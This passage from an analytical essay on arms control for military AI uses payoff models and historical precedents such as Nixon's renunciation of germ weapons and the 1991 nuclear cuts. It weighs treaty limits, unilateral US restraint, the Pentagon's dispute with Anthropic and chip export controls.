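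Gan's invented payoffs fit the simple rule. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 if the other side doesn't respond, and a response in time lowers the cheater's payoff by 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2. If the other side always responds when it catches cheating (q = 1), a country gains by cheating unless the chance of being caught in time, p, is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

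The chance of catching a cheat in time depends on how good the inspectors are and how long they have:

p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Here m is the average rate at which inspectors uncover a breakout, per month, and w is the number of months available. With 12 months, a rate of 0.032 is just enough to give a 32% chance of detection. With 5.7 months, the same rate would give only a 17% chance, and a state could expect to gain by cheating.

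Countries could pay for more inspections, but in Gan's example the cost exceeds the benefit of the agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection would delay that point to 32 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start.

Gan made up these values to illustrate the argument, so the dates are not forecasts. In the main example, a country that breaks out and overtakes the frozen leader still loses the longer race, because the leader restarts and reaches the final milestone first. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, as it could be in a war.

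States in an AI agreement would have to keep the ability to respond to cheating. Under a limit on autonomous weapons, each army would want tested software in storage, drones that could run it, and good defences against the other side's drones. The response need not use the same weapon. Roberts points out that the United States would not respond to Russian biological weapons by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969.

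Software that one army stores as insurance also lets it break out of a treaty faster, and its rival will see this as preparation for cheating. An agreement would probably have to openly allow research and storage, and restrict only what armies field or use. That is a much smaller promise than giving up a weapon, but states would find it easier to believe.

### Four questions for any limit

The rule suggests four questions:

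- Is a breach visible? This decides p.
- Is the banned thing worth little? This decides G.
- Is breakout slow? If it is, the punishment can arrive in time.
- Do both sides gain from the agreement?

The last question matters because q is so low. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no outside power enforces arms control, so states mostly rely on responding in kind to violations. If both sides value an agreement, its collapse would itself punish the violator, and nobody could veto that punishment.

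The answers in the table are rough judgements.

| Limit | Is a breach visible? | Is the banned thing worth little? | Is breakout slow? | Do both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Incident channels | Yes | Yes, since they ban very little | Not relevant | Yes |
| Notice of tests | Yes, for large outdoor tests | Yes | Not relevant | Yes |
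| Caps on large drones | Mostly | No | Yes | Depends on the numbers |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that attack people | Rarely | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Caps on large training runs | Mostly, above a certain size | No | Months, but getting shorter | Only if both fear the result |
| Treaty without Russia | Depends on the ban | Not for members near Russia | Depends on the ban | Members only |

### Nuclear launch, incident channels and test notices

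The United States and China have already promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can check this, because launch systems are among the most closely guarded secrets a state has. A government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might also want a machine that could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that situation, but as far as outsiders know, it still left the last step to officers in a bunker. If even the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War wanted a person there, the promise requires only what most governments would do anyway. It may still calm rivals, as NSCAI argued.

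Incident channels have a good precedent in the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. It barred ships from simulating attacks on each other, gave them signals for announcing their intentions, and set up regular meetings where officers could review complaints. It did not limit the number of ships. An AI version could let an army report that a drone swarm had lost its radio link and was not attacking.

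China tends to close such channels when relations are bad, which makes them much less useful in a crisis. In August 2022 it suspended maritime safety talks with the American military after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

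However, the 1972 agreement depended on routine meetings as well as emergency calls, and the two navies kept meeting through the worst years of the 1980s. The agreement survived even after two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. A country gains no weapon by refusing to answer the phone, and everyone can see that it has refused, so Washington can safely sign such an agreement without trusting Beijing. The channel and the military memorandum that the two governments promised in September are a start, but the Chinese statement about them was "light on details", according to AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Regular meetings between officers would be worth adding.

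In 1988 Washington and Moscow also agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Even after Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving this notice. Armies could likewise announce large swarm tests, particularly near a border.

Test notices are meant to stop a neighbour from mistaking a test for an attack. They wouldn't cover simulations or tests in combat, but a simulation can't cause that mistake.

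### Caps on large drones

A cap on large armed drones is relatively easy to monitor and hard to exceed quickly, because inspectors can count the drones, satellites can see many of their bases, and a factory needs months to build a new fleet.

A cap on large drones would not limit the small drones that have dominated the fighting in Ukraine, because nobody can count them. China also refuses numerical limits on its forces, and would probably suspect that any cap Washington proposed was designed to preserve an American lead. Large drones are still worth capping because they carry heavier weapons much farther than small ones.

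Albertson wants the next nuclear treaty with Russia to focus on inspections and exchanges of information instead of numerical limits, and describes New START after 2023 as a "hollow shell". The same approach might suit drones, with states declaring their bases and numbers without agreeing to a ceiling. China would not have to accept a permanent disadvantage, though it also dislikes declaring its forces.

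### A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people

Many campaigners want to ban machines that choose human targets but allow those that attack vehicles or incoming missiles. Armies would give up less under this rule than under a general ban on autonomous weapons.

It scores badly on three of the four questions. Like any limit on drone software, it would be easy to break quickly and in secret, and Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons. A drone that could find soldiers despite jamming would also be valuable to either army in Ukraine, where infantry do much of the fighting.

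The best reply comes from Koch and colleagues, who wrote for the same institute as Michaela Dodge, the National Institute for Public Policy. Even though they are generally suspicious of arms control, they say that some agreements which states "will inevitably" break can still be worth having because they set international norms, and they give the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. A ban would give officers and engineers a reason to refuse, and it would let other governments name and condemn violations.

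One precedent is the protocol the CCW adopted in 1995, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it. But when it was adopted, armies did not yet rely on such lasers and had other ways of stopping a soldier. Armies may already rely on drones that choose human targets, or will soon. A ban on such drones might restrain armies in small wars, where they care about their reputation, but it would probably not survive a war in which one side was losing.

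### Caps on large training runs

A cap on training is easier to check than any limit on drone software, but a state would gain more by breaking it. A government that expects the side with the best model to win the next war has a strong reason to train one secretly.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because inspections would reveal too many secrets. It makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If both governments believed that superintelligence might escape their control, each would have enough to gain from a treaty to accept some risk to its secrets. In the terms of the rule, this shared fear shrinks G, because neither government wants to be first to build a system it might not control.

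This is a good argument, but it depends on what leaders believe. A president who expected superintelligence to obey would see the same treaty as a reason to cheat. The argument also doesn't apply to the smaller models that armies use for targeting, which both sides want and neither regards as a threat to humanity.

Punishment is another weak point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, starts its enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which governments also used after Salisbury without stopping Russia. But it would build up in stages, starting with confidence-building measures, which makes sense while so little of the verification equipment exists.

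Cutting off the supply of advanced chips would be a better punishment. A few countries control the factories and machines that make them, so they could act within days and wouldn't need the Security Council. But Washington already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten, and China is building its own chip industry.

A treaty could at least make some violations easier to prove. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of cheating, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. It is much easier to see that a country has refused inspectors than to find out what its chips are doing. But when Russia refused New START inspections, Washington's finding of a violation did not bring the inspectors back.

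### A treaty without Russia

Russia blocks agreements on autonomous weapons in the CCW, so the states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines after the CCW adopted rules in 1996 that many of them thought too weak. Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty, and in December 1997, 122 states signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States did not sign.

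The landmine ban is also the best argument against a similar ban on autonomous weapons. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which has used mines heavily in Ukraine. They had given up a weapon that their most dangerous neighbour kept. Such a ban on autonomous weapons would put them in the same position, and they would probably either refuse to join or withdraw as soon as they felt threatened.

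A conditional promise could keep states that expect cheating in a treaty. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise let Poland respond in kind if Russia attacked it with banned machines. Members would then need to keep their own software ready, and the treaty would resemble mutual deterrence more than disarmament.

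Treaties like this can influence countries that never join. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but in the ban's first 20 years its only known use of anti-personnel mines was a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. It had plenty of other weapons, so it gave up little by not using mines. Russia showed no similar restraint. China may be easier to influence than Russia because it sells armed drones abroad. If enough countries refused to buy drones that choose human targets, Chinese manufacturers would have a commercial reason to offer versions that don't, whether or not Beijing had signed a treaty.

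## Does it make sense for the United States to hold back on its own?

The United States could limit its military AI without any treaty. It would not have to bargain with Russia in Geneva, but it would get no inspections and no promises in return. People who argue over American restraint often mean different things by it. They may want the country to:

- not develop a weapon at all, such as a drone that chooses human targets;
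- develop the weapon but limit its use, for example by requiring an operator's approval for each attack;
- slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general models, which companies build mainly for civilians.

Limits on how the United States uses military AI are the easiest to defend, because many of them protect American troops as well as foreign civilians. Giving up autonomous weapons while Russia builds them would probably be a mistake. Slowing frontier AI development unilaterally could make sense, but only briefly and only while American companies are ahead.

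### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those that disabled people without killing them. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and over the next three years the government destroyed its whole stockpile but kept researching defences, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

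Nixon gave up a working arsenal of biological weapons. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, list anthrax and tularaemia to kill people, three diseases to disable them, and two fungi to destroy wheat and rice. But the germs deteriorated in storage, so the army had to replace them every year. Military doctrine also limited the lethal ones to deterring a germ attack by threatening one in return.

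The United States lost very little by giving up biological weapons, because it could still threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that he would do so. Autonomous drones are different, because an army without them could not threaten nuclear war every time an enemy used some.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme grew soon after Nixon's announcement. Zilinskas places the decision to enlarge it between 1969 and 1971, which fits the idea that American restraint encouraged Moscow, but he attributes it to conditions that did not depend on Nixon: the threats Soviet leaders saw abroad, the way their armed forces acquired weapons, and lobbying by biologists who wanted to catch up in genetic engineering. The Soviet Union had also worked on germ weapons throughout the 25 years when the United States had a programme, so an American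 arsenal evidently did not dissuade it. At most, Nixon made a bigger programme look more rewarding, because the Americans had given up their own.

American intelligence may have done more harm than Nixon did, by feeding Moscow a false story about a secret American programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have strengthened the Soviets in a belief they already held, that the Americans had never stopped. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their claim that Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the United States was making one.

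The Soviet documents on the decision to expand are still secret, and most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who had no part in such decisions, according to Zilinskas. The deception may have made the programme larger, but there is too little evidence to tell how much it mattered. The deception also makes 1969 a poor test of whether restraint reassures a rival, because nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if they had believed Nixon.

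His decision did help produce a treaty. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts how Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, though negotiators had always tied the two together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the Americans. It signed the treaty but did not comply with it.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

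On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched tactical (short-range, battlefield) nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

The exchange took days, whereas a treaty would have taken years. Speed mattered because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Washington feared that the Soviet Union would break up with thousands of small warheads scattered across its republics. American commanders also had less use for the weapons because the Warsaw Pact, whose armies the weapons were meant to stop, had dissolved that July.

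Neither country agreed to inspections. Russia later said it had cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters, but nobody could check. By American estimates, Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, compared with about 200 for the United States. American officials have also accused Russia of not keeping all its promises.

That imbalance still annoys officials in Washington. The State Department's Thomas DiNanno told Congress that New START "only constrained the United States" while Russia built a vast arsenal of shorter-range nuclear weapons, The Siasat Daily reported. He was wrong to say "only", because New START also limited Russia's long-range warheads, but he was right that no treaty covered the shorter-range ones. Still, Bush probably made a good decision. He gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose, and the Soviet Union locked up or destroyed thousands of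 warheads just before it collapsed.

### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The United States could still keep the missiles, and it hardly needed more tests because the navy had already shot down a satellite in 2008.

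About three dozen other countries, many of them American allies, had made the same promise by the end of 2023. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do so too, by 155 votes to nine. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India, which had destroyed a satellite in a test in 2019, abstained.

No country carried out a destructive anti-satellite missile test in the three years after the American pledge. That is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because only four countries had ever carried out such a test and years often passed between tests. Most of the governments that later made the same pledge had no anti-satellite missile to test. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which the pledge did not cover.

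Still, the United States gave up almost nothing by making the promise. Everyone can see whether a country keeps it, because exploding satellites leave debris in orbit for years, and few limits on AI would be as easy to check.

### When restraint pays

In all three cases the United States gave up something it hardly needed. Game theory can show why restraint may be sensible in such cases and foolish in others. Suppose the United States and a rival each have to decide whether to hold back from a weapon or go ahead, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the result's value to the United States and the second is its value to the rival. The numbers are invented.

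The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States goes ahead | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Critics of AI arms control generally see the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, the United States gets, say, 5 points by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If the rival goes ahead, the United States gets 1 by going ahead too and 0, its worst result, by holding back alone. It does better by going ahead in either case, and so does the rival. Both therefore go ahead and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

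In a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint but fears being the only one to hold back:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States goes ahead | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them could leave to catch a hare. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p to the United States and going ahead is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better if p is more than two-thirds. A visible first step can help by raising the other side's confidence. American intelligence lowered that confidence with its false story about germ weapons. The 1991 cuts look like a stag hunt, because Gorbachev also wanted fewer loose warheads.

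In the last table, the weapon is unreliable enough to harm its owner:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| United States goes ahead | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better to hold back on some military AI whatever its rival does. The clearest example is a machine that could launch nuclear missiles after misreading radar data. Having such a machine would not make the United States safer, even if Russia had one.

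### How racing can hurt the racer

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the effects of haste in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which n teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and in the simplest version no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Each team chooses how much care to take, s, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how hostile the teams are to each other. An unsafe win is a disaster worth 0 to every team.

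A team that takes slightly less care raises its chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit of care it drops, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But its AI is then more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it wins anyway. These effects balance when:

s = μ ÷ (n × e)

If the result is above 1, every team takes full care. With two countries and μ = 0.5, the formula gives 1.25 if each thinks the other's victory would be only slightly worse than its own (e = 0.2), so both take full care without any agreement. If each thinks the other's victory would be half as good as its own (e = 0.5), both choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each thinks it would be as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the chance rises to 75%.

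More teams make the race more dangerous. More information about who is ahead also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This is awkward for arms control, where openness is usually considered good.

The model can also show what one country gains or loses by being careful alone. With e = 0.5, each country's expected payoff is 0.375 if they race and 0.75 if both take full care. If only the United States took full care, it could never win, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.25. If it instead raised its care from 0.5 to 0.6 while its rival changed nothing, its expected payoff would be 0.362, barely worse than racing, and the chance of a safe result would rise from 50% to about 53%. In the model, then, a country can be slightly more careful on its own without losing much, but not a great deal more careful.

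Military AI differs from this model because the competition has no single winner. An army that fields a bad drone can withdraw it, as long as the failure is small.

### What American policy says now

The United States has never banned autonomous weapons. Its main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without clearly defining "appropriate". It also requires senior officials to review some weapons before the armed forces develop or field them.

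The government has pushed for speed since the start of 2026. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect control of the models. The strategy also required officials to put a right to "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

In June Donald Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He justified it by saying that earlier governments buried AI in bureaucracy while rivals built autonomous weapons "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He wants a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". The memorandum still requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and it makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties.

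Trump also replaced Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the accompanying guidance, which had forbidden agencies to remove people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Trump has not said that he wants machines to make such decisions, but the government has probably lost one of its clearest written statements of restraint.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year. That may be sensible for a fast-changing technology, but a foreign government has little reason to match a promise that Washington may rewrite within 12 months.

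In April the Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets, but did not publish the new version. It describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and says that rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current systems.

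### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. He argued that war is changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures and that the United States needs weapons in quantity as well as quality. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Most of those drones have human pilots, so the figure is better evidence for the value of cheap drones than of autonomous ones.

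The Autonomous Warfare Command is still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. The president can set up a command himself, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

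### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

One attempt to limit American military AI came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It objected to the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". When the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which shut it out of military contracts, and the company sued.

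On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court reasoned that limits Anthropic had trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

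A month earlier a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its views, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

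Both sides were worried about reliability. Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which would put those weapons in the last payoff table. The Pentagon feared that a model would refuse to work in the middle of a battle. An army should want to avoid both problems.

Anthropic's refusal did not hold the country back, because OpenAI and xAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. NSPM-11 then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on and, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A democracy has good reason to leave such decisions to elected officials, but it then depends on them to set limits.

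### What Congress might require

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also prohibit the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon.

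The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI and proposed its own version of the new command, so it was not trying to slow the armed forces down. Several Democrats wanted stricter limits. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, for example, introduced a bill that would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, a ban the committee left out. Congress was still working on the final defence bill in early December.

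Some of these rules resemble the traceability language that American diplomats helped delete in Geneva that September. Congress could therefore impose a domestic limit that the government refused to accept from other countries, and could repeal it without breaking a treaty.

### Giving up autonomous weapons

The United States has the world's most expensive armed forces, so it has good reason to wish autonomous drones did not exist. The Pentagon calls its drone effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated heavily armoured French knights. Hegseth compared the longbow to cheap drones that could defeat costly weapons. But the United States owns more of those costly weapons than anyone else, so its position is closer to that of the knights. In 1969 the biologist Matthew Meselson made a similar argument against germ weapons, which could give small states a cheap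 way to threaten large ones.

The drones would not disappear if the United States renounced them, though. Russia has resisted even vague wording in Geneva, and China would ban almost nothing it is developing. The United States also could not catch up at once if it reversed its decision. Engineers could copy software quickly, but the Pentagon has given itself a year just to set up a headquarters, and it would also need trained crews, tested weapons and factories.

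The choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, at least for drones that attack soldiers and vehicles, so the United States should keep developing them unless it gets something in return. It could give up weapons that nobody can recall or that attack people at random, and it would lose less by doing so because its own commanders would not want them.

### Building weapons but limiting their use

Limits on use let an army keep its ability to respond, and some would be worth having even if no other country adopted them. In a letter to Hegseth about the planned changes to Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned that weaker safeguards could lead American weapons to kill American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in countries that host American bases (Gallego, 2026). The United States might lose a base or the right to fly over a country after one such accident, so an enemy would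 have a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

That argument does not depend on Russian or Chinese goodwill. It is also hard for supporters of rapid adoption to dismiss, since the United States relies heavily on foreign bases to fight its wars. Testing, a way to stop the weapon and good records all make accidents less likely. However, the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that tests weapons by two-thirds. A strict testing rule would have little effect without enough staff to run the tests.

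A requirement that a person approve every attack is harder to justify. Drones could not attack once jamming cut their radio links, which would give an advantage to a rival without such a rule. An American commander might lose soldiers while waiting for a signal. The United States could instead require approval whenever the link works, and allow a drone that loses contact to attack only tanks or artillery in an area its operator has already chosen. This looser rule would risk more mistakes than a strict one, but American troops would be more likely to follow it in a desperate fight.

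The case for a limit is much stronger for nuclear weapons. The United States has submarines that can retaliate after a surprise attack, so it gains little from a machine that can launch without the president. The Senate draft would write the ban into law, making the promise more durable than a memorandum that the next president can replace.

### Slowing frontier AI

A pause in frontier AI would affect far more than the armed forces. Its supporters can cite the race model, in which a country that is ahead can take some extra care. In September, Trump said the United States was leading China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News. If the lead were 12 months and American companies spent four of them on safety work, Chinese developers moving at the same speed would still be eight months behind. Companies that copy American models by training on their answers would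 also have no stronger American models to copy during the pause.

But Trump's figure looks too high, since the best openly available Chinese models seem to be only months behind. If the lead were four months, the same pause would use it up. Trump also drew the opposite conclusion from his estimate. He said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, and that he intended to keep the lead.

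A longer pause would make little sense for the United States unless China paused too. A short delay before releasing an especially dangerous model is easier to justify, because the United States would be among the first victims if the model escaped control or helped terrorists. Neither would do much to constrain drones, whose software needs far less computing power.

### Slowing rivals with chip controls

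Washington can also try to hold China back instead of limiting itself. In October 2022 it barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and it has changed the rules several times since.

American export controls on chips have had some effect. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 advanced chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that his policy worked, but Liang had no obvious reason to do so.

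The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a very capable one on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the first American rules. Washington banned the H800 a year after the first controls, but Chinese buyers already had many. Smugglers bring in other chips, probably tens of thousands a year or more. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which helps build the Chinese chip industry that Washington wants to hold back.

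American policy has been inconsistent too. In April 2025 the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, then let them resume that summer. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. Rediff reported that after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

The controls are better at slowing the development of large models than at keeping AI out of weapons. Ukraine reported finding an Nvidia module in a Russian drone despite Western sanctions.

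Export controls on chips may also make Chinese restraint less likely. A longer American lead would leave more time for caution, but Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to keep China weak. In the race model, that hostility raises e, so both countries take less care. Washington could offer to relax the controls if China accepted inspections of its data centres. That would give China something to gain from an agreement, though Washington could not easily take back chips already sold.
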